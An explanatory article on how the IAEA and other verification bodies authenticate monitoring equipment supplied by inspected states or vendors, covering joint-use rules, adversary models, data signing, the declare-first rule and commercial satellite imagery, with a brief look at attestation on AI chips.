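# Authenticating monitoring equipment supplied by states or commercial vendors

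## Why inspectors depend on equipment they did not make

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology sometimes appoint an international organisation, or verification body, to check compliance. This body relies largely on instruments such as cameras, seals, scales, radiation detectors, satellite images and, in some proposals about artificial intelligence, security features inside computer chips. It makes few of these itself. Some belong to the plants it inspects, and others come from member states or from companies that answer to a government. Authentication is how the verification body establishes that a monitoring system shows true conditions and that nobody has manipulated it.

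Much of the practical experience comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since 1962.

### What the IAEA checks, and with what

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts "safeguards", which are IAEA checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each state concludes its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Here, "the inspected state" means both the state under examination and its operators, the companies and institutes that run its reactors, enrichment plants and fuel factories.

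The aim of safeguards is to detect in good time if a significant quantity of nuclear material leaves peaceful use, and to deter anyone from trying. The main method is bookkeeping. Operators keep accounts for defined zones called material balance areas, and for each zone the Agency has to state how much material is missing from the books over a given period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured

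Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books then show 550 kg. If the stock-taking finds 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The difference may be due to theft or ordinary measurement error, which is why the model agreement requires the Agency to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure. The figure also depends on instruments that can be tampered with, since someone could hide the gap by adjusting the scale to read 2 kg too high.

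Inspectors use different instruments to detect different kinds of loss. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), they find whole missing items by counting fuel assemblies or containers and comparing the count with the records. To check whether part of an item is missing, they weigh it and measure the gamma rays or neutrons it emits, which is accurate to within a few per cent. A thief who took a little at a time would stay within that margin, so inspectors also take samples for laboratory analysis, where the error is typically below 1%.

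These measurements describe the material only at the time they are taken, so inspectors use cameras and seals to cover the time between inspections. A seal shows whether somebody has opened the container but does not prevent them from doing so. The IAEA (2022) adds in its glossary of safeguards terms that inspectors must check the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, since someone could cut through the container and leave the seal intact. Some seals have a battery and a fibre-optic loop and log every opening. A broken seal or a blocked camera does not prove theft, but it means that the Agency no longer knows what happened in the interval and may have to measure the material again.

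Other installed instruments supply the evidence directly. An IAEA guide for states on assisting inspections (2014) describes how, at some research reactors, an ultrasonic sensor measures the flow of water in the cooling loop and other sensors measure its temperature. The Agency uses these readings to calculate the reactor's power, and uses the power to calculate how much plutonium the core has produced. A false temperature reading would therefore make the plutonium figure wrong.

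The Agency uses a large amount of equipment. In 2009 it carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, had 1,133 video cameras in place and checked more than 28,000 seals.

### Why the equipment comes from others

In an automated plant, material moves through closed and often radioactive process areas where an inspector with a handheld detector cannot follow it. The instruments have to be installed inside the process, and they are expensive. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, concluded that sharing such instruments with the operator or the state's authorities had become "the only viable solution" if the IAEA was to meet its goals for efficiency and effectiveness. Both were practitioners, Keith Tolk at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories and M. Zendel at the IAEA. They gave no cost figures to support their conclusion, and they warned that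 the extra protection a shared instrument needs can cost more than the sharing saves.

The IAEA depends on its hosts even when it owns the equipment. By 2014 it had hundreds of unattended monitoring systems recording day and night in nuclear facilities. The facility operator provides the floor space and electricity, helps lay the cables, and often arranges the internet connection. The IAEA said that installed systems commonly remain unchanged for more than a decade, which gives anyone with access to the building plenty of time to study them.

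The design of safeguards equipment also often starts outside the IAEA. Member states run support programmes that help develop the equipment. The IAEA defines its needs, coordinates the programmes, and tests and evaluates what they produce.

The law is another reason inspectors depend on equipment they did not make. According to an IAEA article on national accounting systems, the basic idea of the committee that drew up the model agreement in 1970 was that a national organisation in each state would lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. Two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 put this into effect. Paragraph 7 requires the state to keep a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material, and gives the Agency the task of verifying the system's findings. Paragraph 31 requires the Agency to "make full use" of the state's system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating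 its work.

Neither paragraph 7 nor paragraph 31 mentions sharing instruments, but paragraph 32 lists a measurement system among the things a state's accounting system must contain. If the Agency has to make full use of the accounting system, it has reason to use the plant's scales and detectors too. Tolk and Zendel accordingly listed paragraphs 7 and 31 as a legal commitment behind joint use. The IAEA's 2014 guide makes the weaker claim that sharing is "consistent with" paragraph 31, though it quotes the paragraph without the word "unnecessary", which makes the duty look stricter than it is.

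The missing word, "unnecessary", matters because the same agreement also protects the IAEA's independence. Paragraph 7 requires verification to include independent measurements and observations by the IAEA. Paragraph 74 allows it to make its own measurements of all material under safeguards and to check that instruments work and are properly calibrated. Paragraph 75 lets it arrange to use its own equipment, but it may install that equipment or apply its own seals only where the state has agreed to this in the detailed arrangements that accompany the treaty text. On a natural reading, a second measurement is not "unnecessary" when the IAEA has no good reason to believe the first. The agreement pushes the IAEA towards using equipment that belongs to the inspected state, but leaves it responsible for making sure that the resulting measurements can be trusted.

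### Two fears

Any arrangement for supplied equipment has to deal with the verification body's fear of receiving false data and the inspected state's fear that the equipment will be used to spy on it.

Falsification is hard to rule out after the fact. People often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. Tolk and Zendel wrote that without adequate protection, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". The Agency then cannot defend its conclusions, even if every number is correct. The IAEA's glossary defines a security critical component as a hardware or software part that holds sensitive information on which the equipment's security depends. If someone compromises that part, the Agency can no longer use the equipment's output as an independent measurement.

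Inspected states have long worried that monitoring equipment will reveal too much. A camera in an enrichment plant, for example, can film the machinery along with the containers. INFCIRC/153 therefore limits the Agency to the minimum information it needs and obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state may also ask for a special accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process step, so that the Agency can balance what goes in against what comes out. The state and the Agency negotiate whether data may leave the plant electronically. If the state refuses, inspectors review the recordings on site.

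The fear of spying becomes acute when the object is a weapon. The UK government (2010), in a working paper on dismantling nuclear warheads, expected inspectors to ask for access to highly sensitive facilities and weapon components, and insisted that the host would have to manage that access carefully. Specialists in this field have given the two fears, or rather the remedies for them, their usual names. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, defined the pair for a meeting in Beijing:

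- **Authentication** is the process by which the monitoring party gains confidence that the reported characteristics of an object reflect its true state.
- **Certification** is the process by which the host gains confidence that sensitive information about the object or facility remains secure.

Here, "certified equipment" means equipment that the inspected state, rather than the inspector, has certified. The state certifies that the device does only what both sides agreed and leaks no other information.

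Each task would be manageable alone, but a measure that reassures one side can alarm the other. An encrypted data link makes it harder for an operator to read or alter the readings, but it also stops the operator from seeing what data leaves the building. Marleau pointed to the same difficulty with digital computers. The host will want to own the machine and examine it closely, and the inspector then cannot be sure that the code does what it should. Brotz, also at Sandia, described certification and authentication as a primary challenge for disarmament verification, one that grows as the equipment becomes more complex and specialised.

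Tolk (2007) defined authentication more broadly than a computer scientist might, as the procedures that verify that equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises the results. One part of this is data authentication, which uses cryptography to show that a record came from a particular sensor, dates from the right time, and has not changed since. It cannot show that the sensor had a clear view. The IAEA's 2014 guide mentions lead blankets that operators hang around a spent fuel pond to shield workers from radiation, and that can also interfere with the Agency's monitors. Every reading taken behind such a blanket could be wrong even if its digital signature is valid.

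Authentication also requires physical measures. The IAEA puts sensors, cables and data cabinets in tamper-indicating enclosures, which show visible or electronic signs if someone has opened them. Before it approves a type of equipment, it does a vulnerability assessment, a formal study of the equipment's security and how an adversary could defeat it.

### Who supplies the equipment

How serious each fear is depends on where the equipment came from. The simplest case is equipment from the inspected state. The IAEA may use readings from the operator's own scales in its calculations, or the national authority may lend inspectors a viewing device for spent fuel. Equipment is called joint-use when its data serve both the IAEA and the operator or authorities. The inspected state has little to fear from a device it already owns, but the verification body has a great deal to fear, because the party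 with a motive to hide a diversion has had possession of the instrument. The IAEA's rules for joint use therefore treat the partner as a potential adversary.

When a third state supplies the equipment, much of the concern shifts from the inspectors to the inspected state, which wants to know what else the equipment contains. A laboratory in a distant country has no obvious reason to help the inspected state cheat, unless the two are allies. But its government may want to see a rival accused, or to learn what goes on inside the rival's plants.

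A company that sells satellite images or processors to hundreds of customers may not care what the inspectors conclude, but its government may care and may have the legal power to make the company withhold a product, change it or hand over data. "Supplier state" therefore means either a state that provides equipment or a state that has legal power over the company providing it.

### The same question in a computer chip

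Proposals to verify agreements on AI raise this problem with the processors that train and run AI models. The relevant feature is attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The technique already exists for ordinary equipment. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, covers proof that a network device is not counterfeit and runs only authorised software. In an example from the IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023), a server holding a valuable machine-learning model relies on attestation from a device before sending it the model. In an AI agreement, the verification body would take the server's place, and the chips would sit in the inspected state's data centres. But the signature depends on keys and circuits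 that a manufacturer built in, and the manufacturer may be a company in one of the rival states. China has reason to ask whether American chips in a Chinese data centre also report to Washington, and whether the same chips in an American data centre would report an American violation.

### Five answers and three disputes

Five main approaches aim to let a verification body rely on supplied equipment and stay independent. With joint-use equipment, the IAEA shares the instrument and authenticates it as if its owner were hostile. The Agency also buys commercial satellite images from many suppliers, so that no single government controls the evidence. A third approach, which comes mainly from work on warhead dismantlement, is for the parties to design the equipment jointly. For AI chips, some would rely on the manufacturer's built-in security, while others would measure from outside, using separate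 devices or human inspectors, without relying on the rival's chips.

Supporters of these answers disagree about whether examination can find a flaw that the maker put in, whether the supplier's government can cut off the service or use it for its own ends, and whether a state can be stopped from spying through its equipment once that equipment is inside another state.

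## Share the operator's equipment, but treat its owner as an adversary

The IAEA will use an instrument that belongs to the plant it is inspecting, as long as nobody at the plant can tamper with it unnoticed. The operator may have paid for the instrument and may need it to run the process. But once its readings count as evidence, Agency staff seal it and decide who may open it, as well as who sees the data and when.

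### What the Agency gains and what it risks

According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, an operator or national authority may ask to share the Agency's equipment, and the Agency may ask to share theirs. Tolk and Zendel listed the reasons for agreeing. The Agency may get data that strictly separate equipment could not provide, and it can split the cost of buying, maintaining and running the instrument. Inspections may burden the operator less, and inspectors and technicians may receive less radiation. The pressure to share has probably grown since they wrote. Finch, Hamel and colleagues noted in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (2019) that more facilities were coming under safeguards and that the Agency's budget was not growing in proportion.

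Sharing equipment can harm the Agency's reputation, because people may doubt its independence when its evidence comes from the inspected party's own instrument. Tolk and Zendel also warned that the data are harder to protect and the safeguards easier to defeat. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs knows what it will miss, and one who can read its output can plan a theft to fit the readings. The IAEA's 2014 guide set conditions to address these dangers. Sharing must leave the IAEA's verification independent and as effective as before, the data must be reliable and authenticated, and authentication should not cost more than sharing saves.

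The Agency's internal rule on joint use of safeguards equipment with an external party is Policy Paper 20, which came into force on 26 April 2006. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, cited it as the policy that governs how the Agency negotiates each joint-use arrangement. It is uncertain whether the policy still applies. No published successor is known, and the Agency listed no policy papers among the sources for its 2022 glossary.

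The rule seems to have changed little in substance. In the glossary, the IAEA defines a joint-use arrangement as a set of documents that set out the procedures for sharing and any extra measures needed to keep the Agency's conclusions independent. The Agency authorises the equipment for the particular case of sharing described in those documents. In 2019 Finch and colleagues still gave the same two requirements as the older sources: approval by the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who heads the Agency's inspection department, and an independent vulnerability assessment. But they took much of their account from Tolk and Zendel's slides, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the policy is unchanged.

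### An opponent who knows everything except the keys

The protection an instrument needs depends on who might attack it. Tolk and colleagues described the assumed adversary as the facility operator, backed by the host state. Tolk and Zendel called this adversary the "National Level Threat" and set out what designers should expect from it.

The adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private cryptographic keys. It can probably get an identical instrument and practise on it. It employs cryptographers and specialists in breaking into computers, has a state's computing power, and may know of unpublished flaws in the operating system. It also has factories, so if its technicians damage an enclosure while breaking in, they can replace it with an exact counterfeit.

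The adversary's other great advantage is that the instrument sits in its building. The adversary can reach everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the cables, and has as much time as it likes. It can run the plant under different conditions and watch how the equipment responds. It can also pick up the faint electromagnetic signals that the electronics give off, which can reveal when the instrument is taking a measurement.

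Cryptographers make similar assumptions about their opponents, because designs tend to leak and a leaked key is easy to replace. But an instrument has some secrets that nobody can replace. Suppose a motion sensor switches on a camera. An operator who can see the signal between them can move objects past the sensor at different speeds and find out how slowly something must move to escape notice. Tolk and Zendel therefore wanted the Agency to disguise any signal that one device uses to trigger another.

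The adversary can also deliberately shield a detector from what it should measure, as lead blankets around a spent fuel pond may do by accident, or build elaborate radioactive sources to imitate missing material. The Agency has to counter such tricks by other means, such as a camera pointed at the detector or a reference sample of known content that an inspector brings to test it.

Assuming a national adversary is demanding, and the Agency does so even with cooperative partners. The adversary has complete access outside the enclosures, but the scheme assumes that the parts inside are the ones the Agency examined and approved. The seals would not protect against a flaw that the maker built in beforehand.

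### From the first drawings to the recovery plan

The Agency's procedure follows the equipment through its life, ideally starting at the design stage. Tolk and Zendel wanted the Agency involved early in the design of both the instrument and the plant around it. Experience had shown that adding authentication to a finished design was expensive, and they thought it might sometimes be impossible. The IAEA now promotes this approach as "safeguards by design". It stresses that it is adding no new requirements, only asking designers to consider the existing ones from the first concept onwards to avoid costly refits.

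Tolk and colleagues described a plant where this had not been done. The designers had put the sensors far from the electronics that digitised their signals, and the builders had laid the long cables between them without any protection. A cable that carries raw data is part of the measuring instrument, and anyone with access to one of these could have fed in a false signal. After the flaw was discovered, technicians had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit, which is pipe that shows if someone has cut into it. Cable can only be pulled through a limited length of pipe, so they also had to add junction boxes along the route, each with its own seal, and inspectors had to check all of it. The plant could have avoided much of the conduit if the electronics had been closer to the sensors. Tolk and colleagues did not give the plant's location or the cost.

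The next step is the joint-use arrangement, which the Deputy Director General must approve. Finch and colleagues noted that everyone who shares the equipment must be a party to the arrangement. Besides the IAEA and the operator, this can include the state's nuclear regulator and a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, which covers the European Union, or ABACC, the joint agency of Brazil and Argentina. The arrangement should settle who calibrates the instrument and how routine maintenance works, since the operator will no longer be able to open it at will.

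The equipment must then pass a vulnerability assessment of the system as the parties will use it, in addition to the ordinary approval process, which is already long. According to Haddal, DeLand and colleagues in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, prototypes go through field trials in working facilities and then a review by an independent third party. If a member state's support programme is developing the device, a different state's programme carries out the review. The Agency also tests finished systems at its headquarters before installing them. An unattended system typically runs there for 90 days, about as long as it must later run between inspectors' visits.

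A second assessment is necessary because sharing changes what an attacker can do. A scale that is secure enough when only inspectors see its output may not be once the operator gets a live copy. Any modification after the review may also introduce a weakness that the reviewers never saw, so Haddal and colleagues recommended a new review each time. They also noted that approval can take several years, so equipment may reach the field with protection designed for older attacks.

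According to Tolk and colleagues, all sensors, all cables carrying raw data, any stored cryptographic keys, and the cabinets that process unsigned data have to be inside a tamper-indicating enclosure or conduit. A locked cupboard is normally not enough, since a skilled intruder may open it without leaving a trace. The rule also covers equipment in transit and in storage, when an adversary might be alone with it for days.

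Enclosures only help if inspectors examine their surfaces, both systematically and at random. Many of these surfaces are hard to reach, and a visit may need an escort from the plant's staff and sometimes scaffolding. Electronic intrusion sensors can replace much of this work. Tolk and colleagues thought that with several layers of such sensors, inspectors might only need to examine the enclosure when something looked wrong.

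The other way to reduce the work is to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible. The device uses a secret key to calculate a code from each record. Anyone who changes a record without the key cannot produce a matching code, so the Agency will notice the change. Beyond that point, the cable needs no special protection, and the computer that stores the data often needs no seal. Tolk and colleagues knew of at least one installation that sent signed data over the host country's network and stored them on the host's computers. The host could still delete records, but it could not replace them with convincing false ones.

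A signature does not keep a reading secret, so if the Agency wants to withhold one from the operator, the device has to encrypt it as well as sign it. Tolk and Zendel counted any unencrypted data that leaves an enclosure as already shared. The Agency may also encrypt transmissions to assure states that their information stays confidential, according to the IAEA's 2011 handbook.

After authenticating the instrument, the Agency applies either its own seals or common seals that it shares with the partner. The operator may not open the equipment without an inspector present. Agency staff do all maintenance on security-critical parts. If the operator wants a software update, the Agency has to approve it in advance and will probably install it too. A large update may require another vulnerability review.

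These rules can leave an operator owning a broken instrument that it is not allowed to repair. However, the operator does not pay to maintain the parts the Agency controls. It can agree to a secure remote connection, which may let the Agency install updates and do some maintenance without sending anyone. According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, some operators provide a sealed store for spare parts at their own plant so that repairs do not have to wait for a shipment.

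Finally, every system needs a recovery plan, a written procedure for restoring confidence in the equipment if someone may have compromised it. The plan may be needed even when the cause is innocent. In an example from the IAEA's guide, staff have to break the seal on a door to stop a water leak behind it from causing electrical damage, and should then report it. Even then, a new stock-taking may follow, which is slow and expensive for both sides.

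### Why the operator has to declare first

The operator's most persistent complaint is that the Agency withholds some of the instrument's readings, even when they measure the operator's own material, until it receives the operator's declaration of how much material there is. Tolk and Zendel explained that all measurements contain errors, and an operator who knows the readings could alter the declaration to take advantage of those errors.

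As an example with invented figures, suppose a plant has 100 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, and each actually holds 12,000 kg. A scale weighs them with a standard error of 6 kg. Its errors are random, so about half the readings are slightly high and half slightly low.

Now suppose the operator sees the readings before making its declaration. One cylinder holds 12,000 kg but reads 11,995 kg. The operator takes out 5 kg and declares 11,995 kg, which is now correct. Another also holds 12,000 kg but reads 12,005 kg. The operator removes nothing and declares 12,005 kg, which is 5 kg too much. The two declarations add up to 24,000 kg, the amount the cylinders held at the start, even though the operator has taken 5 kg.

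The operator can do the same with all 100. For random errors with the usual bell-shaped distribution, the average size of an error is the standard error multiplied by √(2/π), so the total comes to:

average shortfall of a low reading = 6 kg × 0.80 ≈ 4.8 kg

material removed = 50 cylinders × 4.8 kg ≈ 240 kg

The theft defeats both of the comparisons that should reveal it. The IAEA explains in its glossary that a thief who leaves the records unchanged risks being caught when inspectors compare their own measurements with the declared figures. A thief who adjusts the records to show the loss has to hope that the resulting gap in the books looks like measurement error. Here every declared figure matches the measured one, and the cylinders that read high offset the loss, so there is hardly any gap in the books.

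The same theft is much riskier if the operator has to declare first. Suppose it takes 2.4 kg from every cylinder, again 240 kg in all, and declares 12,000 kg for each. No single reading would look suspicious, since 2.4 kg is well within the scale's error. But random errors partly cancel out when inspectors add up the readings. The total of 100 readings has a standard error of 6 kg × √100, or 60 kg, and it would fall about 240 kg short of the declared total. A shortfall of four standard errors would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 times.

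This simplified example assumes that the Agency relies on a single set of weighings. If inspectors weighed all 100 cylinders again, they would find the same 240 kg gap. Reweighing a handful would probably not be enough, because the discrepancy in any one cylinder is smaller than the scale's error. A real operator would also avoid perfect matches, which would look odd. Still, withholding the readings requires no extra equipment and removes the operator's opportunity to match them.

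Data on device failures also need protection, because an operator who knows when a device has failed knows when nobody is watching. Tolk and Zendel considered this especially dangerous with seals. The Agency's general policy is therefore to avoid sharing data, although almost every joint-use arrangement includes some sharing. According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, the usual practice is to share data with the state authority on agreed terms. Sometimes the full set goes to the Agency and part of it to the state.

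The delay can be a serious problem for a plant that has to make decisions by the hour. The IAEA's glossary has since described a "near real time system" that could shorten it. The system automatically compares the operator's declarations with the safeguards instruments' records, then notifies the operator that the two match and the next step may go ahead. This is most useful before a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a spent fuel canister shut. The operator still has to make its declaration before it gets the result.

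### Experience at Springfields and Rokkasho, and in Euratom

There is little public evidence about how joint use works in practice. The best-documented technical attempt is the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which Sandia developed for equipment that an operator already has. The device sits in the instrument's signal path, as close to the sensor as possible, and copies the data byte by byte. The operator's stream still goes to the control room, while the inspectors receive a signed and encrypted copy. Finch and colleagues reported a field test at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in north-west England, where the device passed its copy to the inspectors' computer and to Euratom's data collection system. They gave no results from the test, and they worked for the laboratory that built the device.

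The design avoids two of the worst burdens of joint use, since the operator does not have to give up its instrument or wait for its own data. But the device can only authenticate the signal that reaches it, so if someone tampers with the sensor, or with the short stretch of cable before the device, the inspectors will receive an authenticated copy of false data. And because the operator sees every reading immediately, the Agency cannot withhold readings until the declaration arrives. A branching device attached to the scale in the example above would not have prevented the loss of the 240 kg.

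A copy of the operator's data is therefore more useful for following objects than for measuring the amount of material. Finch and colleagues chose a promising case for this, a plant Sweden has designed to seal spent fuel in canisters for permanent burial. The Agency makes its last accounting measurement before the fuel goes into a canister. After that nobody will see the fuel again, and nobody can check it once it is underground, so inspectors need to know that each canister has moved through drying, lidding, welding and testing without a detour.

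The cranes in such a plant weigh what they lift, and the driverless vehicles that carry the canisters produce similar data. Inspectors could match weights with movements to tell full canisters from empty ones and follow their routes. Finch and colleagues thought operators were unlikely to consider these data sensitive. It also matters less if the operator sees the weights first, because a missing fuel assembly would change the weight by far more than a crane scale's error. This was a proposal, however, and the cranes would need the same authentication as any other shared instrument.

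The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is a harder case. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium, so inspectors cannot simply count objects. The IAEA warns in its glossary that bookkeeping alone is unlikely to reveal a theft where a plant's inventory or throughput is very large, because even a small percentage error amounts to a lot of material. The case for building instruments into the process is strongest at such plants. Finch and colleagues cited the Agency's experience at Rokkasho as a precedent for equipment sharing and early design, but did not describe how well the sharing had worked. The precedent shows that joint use has reached a large and sensitive plant, but it is little evidence of whether the safeguards there would stop a determined state.

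Euratom's inspectors have faced the same choice for decades. *Authentication of Installed Instrumentation and Validation of Operators Equipment for Safeguards Use* (Smith, Chare et al., 1990) describes how Euratom's safeguards directorate spent five years testing, buying and calibrating a large number of modern instruments and putting them into routine use. These included automatic stations that measure the flow of nuclear material, and systems that collect and transmit data. For operators' own equipment, the directorate had the separate task of validating both the instrument and its software.

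Euratom later automated much of its data collection with a system called RADAR, which gathers instrument readings over a network and can be operated remotely. A companion program helps inspectors analyse the readings. A new Euratom safeguards regulation, whose explanatory text is on EU Monitor, requires operators of complex installations to declare each installation's basic technical characteristics early so that planners can include safeguards from the start, a remedy the IAEA has also arrived at.

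The IAEA and Euratom also share equipment with each other. The IAEA counts a regional authority as an "external party", along with states and operators, so under Tolk and Zendel's rule it has to regard Euratom's inspectors as potential adversaries, even though they check the same plants for the same kind of fraud. The rule applies to Euratom because its member states are the ones under inspection, and the IAEA has promised the rest of the world that it will reach its own conclusion.

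### "Why don't you trust us?"

Partners in joint-use arrangements often find the restrictions frustrating. According to Tolk and Zendel, they ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They have provided an instrument, sometimes at the Agency's request, and now need an escort to open it and permission to update it.

They replied that in many cases the trust the partner wanted would allow it to alter the equipment or the data. The Agency's conclusion would then depend on the partner's honesty, which is what the Agency is there to check. They added that inspectors have no authority to grant such trust, which would require a directive from the Director General.

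Applying the rule to everyone also has a diplomatic advantage. An operator can accept the restrictions without admitting that anyone has cause to doubt it, which would be difficult if the Agency sealed only the instruments of states it suspected.

Tolk and colleagues gave operators a more practical reason to accept authentication. An unprotected system can produce false data because of a fault or because someone has interfered with it without the operator's knowledge. The operator may then be suspected of diverting material and face the cost and disruption of an investigation. If the Agency can show that the data are authentic, an honest operator has better evidence in its defence.

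These arguments justify the seals better than they justify every restriction on data. There is a clear reason to withhold a weight before the declaration, and the example of the cylinders shows how much could be at stake. It is harder to see what an operator gains from knowing that its own crane has just lifted a canister. The Agency's practice allows for such differences, since what to share and when is set separately in each arrangement. Tolk and colleagues accepted that the delay may still be too long for a plant to tolerate, and thought joint use might then be the wrong choice.

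Some equipment cannot meet the rules. It may be too old to take a signing device, or its sensors may be in a place that cannot be enclosed. Instead of refusing to use it, the Agency can, for example, agree with the partner on extra, case-specific measures to make up for what is missing. Tolk and Zendel allowed the Agency to use data from such equipment if those measures could establish that the data were authentic.

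Where inspectors cannot authenticate the equipment, its readings may still be of some use. The Agency can check this "non-trusted" data for inconsistencies with its other evidence. If the operator's flow meter shows a transfer that the operator's declaration omits, inspectors can ask about it even if the meter is not secure. Agreement between the meter and the declaration proves much less, since the operator could have falsified both.

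The Agency can also test how well the operator measures. According to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors may watch the operator calibrate its instruments, ask it to measure reference materials that the Agency supplies, and take samples to check the quality of its laboratory work. These checks show that the operator can measure correctly, but not that it did so after the inspectors left. To verify that, the Agency needs its own equipment, and it must pay the full cost of the instrument, installation and maintenance visits.

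## Buy satellite images on the open market instead of relying on intelligence agencies

A satellite can photograph a site without the operator's help, and nobody on the ground can reach its camera. But for most of the IAEA's history, detailed overhead images came from a few national intelligence services, which chose what the Agency saw and when. The Agency could not tell what they had left out, and an inspected state could dismiss the images as the work of an enemy. Buying images from companies seemed to offer a way around both problems.

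The Agency learned the value of overhead pictures in Iraq, where the United States told it about undeclared nuclear sites after the 1991 Gulf War. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's series of conversations with practitioners, describes how inspectors used pictures from high-flying U-2 aircraft to prepare for visits, even to sites they already knew. Governments passed intelligence through their missions in Vienna to the Director General and the head of the Iraq team, who shared it only with people who needed it. One participant stressed that, over time, much of the information came because the Agency had asked for it.

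Iraq had just lost a war and was in a poor position to object to the source. North Korea had more room to refuse.

### North Korea in 1993

After its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and the IAEA took samples to check. Plutonium from spent fuel contains plutonium-241, about 5% of which decays into americium-241 each year. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the separation took place. Jasani, Richter and colleagues report in *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards* that the IAEA found three different amounts of americium. These amounts indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which meant that North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared.

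Inspectors could not tell from the samples where the evidence of the other separations was. With information from other sources, the Agency picked out two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, that it believed held nuclear waste. At one of them, inspectors were allowed to see only one floor of a military building that also had a floor below ground. In February 1993 the Agency requested a "special inspection", its procedure for going beyond the sites a state has declared.

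At a closed meeting that month, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency, saw American satellite photographs of Yongbyon. Earlier photographs showed the building under construction with its lower floor visible, and later ones showed that floor covered with earth. The Board backed the request for access.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. In its statement, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/419, it said Agency officials were relying on "intelligence information" that was "fabricated by the United States". The statement also said North Korea would not reconsider until the IAEA returned to "independence and impartiality". At the end of the year it agreed to a single round of inspections at seven declared facilities but still refused access to the two suspected waste sites.

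The accusation left out the samples, which were the Agency's own evidence and would have raised the same doubts without any photographs. But the photographs pointed to a particular building, and they belonged to a government hostile to North Korea. Other states largely had to trust that government's account of where the photographs came from.

Jasani and colleagues argued that the Agency could have supported its request with images already on sale from Russia and the French SPOT satellites. This seems optimistic. SPOT's sharpest images had a resolution of 10 metres, so a building 50 metres long would have been about five pixels long. Russia was selling images with a resolution of about 2 metres by the time they wrote, but even a sharp image would have been of limited use if it was taken after the earth went in. A company can sell an earlier image only if its satellite happened to take one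 at the time.

Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, made a similar argument at the 1995 NPT conference. He said it did not seem reasonable for the Agency to do without a type of information that anyone could buy, and that an international organisation would do better to get its images from several sources or from an international satellite agency.

### How the market opened

The American Landsat programme had provided public images from space since 1972, but its first satellite could not distinguish objects smaller than about 80 metres across. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, considered SPOT-1, launched in 1986, the first commercial satellite with any potential for verification, though that potential was limited.

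Ikonos, an American satellite launched on 24 September 1999, was the first to provide commercial images with a resolution of better than a metre. In *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (2021), Lafitte, Johnson and three IAEA colleagues wrote that this resolution made the images suitable for safeguards. They explained that an analyst can detect the construction of a large nuclear complex at 10 metres. At better than half a metre, the analyst can tell a container from a cask or a cylinder, and measure the height of a building.

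By then the Agency also had a firmer legal basis for using such material. In 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. Andersson (2000) wrote in *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, that the protocol allowed the Agency to use open sources to look for undeclared nuclear activities. Andersson worked for a Swedish satellite-image company, so he had a stake in whether the Agency bought images. He proposed a unit of four experts who would handle three cases a week and several hundred images a year, for about $1.5 million. A team of three would have cost about $0.9 million.

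The IAEA set up its Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001. According to Pabian, the unit was meant to give the Agency an independent ability to analyse images and combine them with other information. The Agency could then choose which site to look at and have its own staff interpret the images.

### From a question to an inspection

Staff who evaluate a state may use satellite images to find out whether a site contains the buildings on the state's plan, or whether a supposedly closed mine is still working. Quevenco (2016), in *Completing the picture*, an article in the IAEA's magazine, wrote that analysts routinely use the images to check what states have declared, help plan inspections, follow changes at known nuclear sites and look for undeclared ones.

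The best sensor depends on what the analyst needs to find out. Ordinary optical images are the easiest to read, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own signal and work at night and through cloud. If a satellite passes twice along almost the same path, analysts can compare the two radar echoes to find where something has moved, even when the change is hard to see in a photograph. Lafitte and colleagues considered this particularly useful for large yards where operators store uranium in casks. A related technique measures how far the ground has risen or sunk, to within a few millimetres in ideal conditions, and may reveal tunnelling. Infrared sensors can detect the heat from a working plant, but in 2021 the commercial ones were too coarse for anything but large facilities.

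Analysts also have to trade detail against area. In its sharpest mode, a radar satellite can resolve about 25 centimetres but covers only 3 by 3 kilometres. In a wide view, it covers 400 by 400 kilometres at a resolution of 20 to 50 metres. The Agency therefore uses radar to find signs of activity over a large area, then looks at a promising spot with a sharper sensor. Satellites also need to return often, because a lorry may be at a site for only an hour. Planet, an American company with more than 180 satellites in 2021, advertised up to 12 images a day of the same place.

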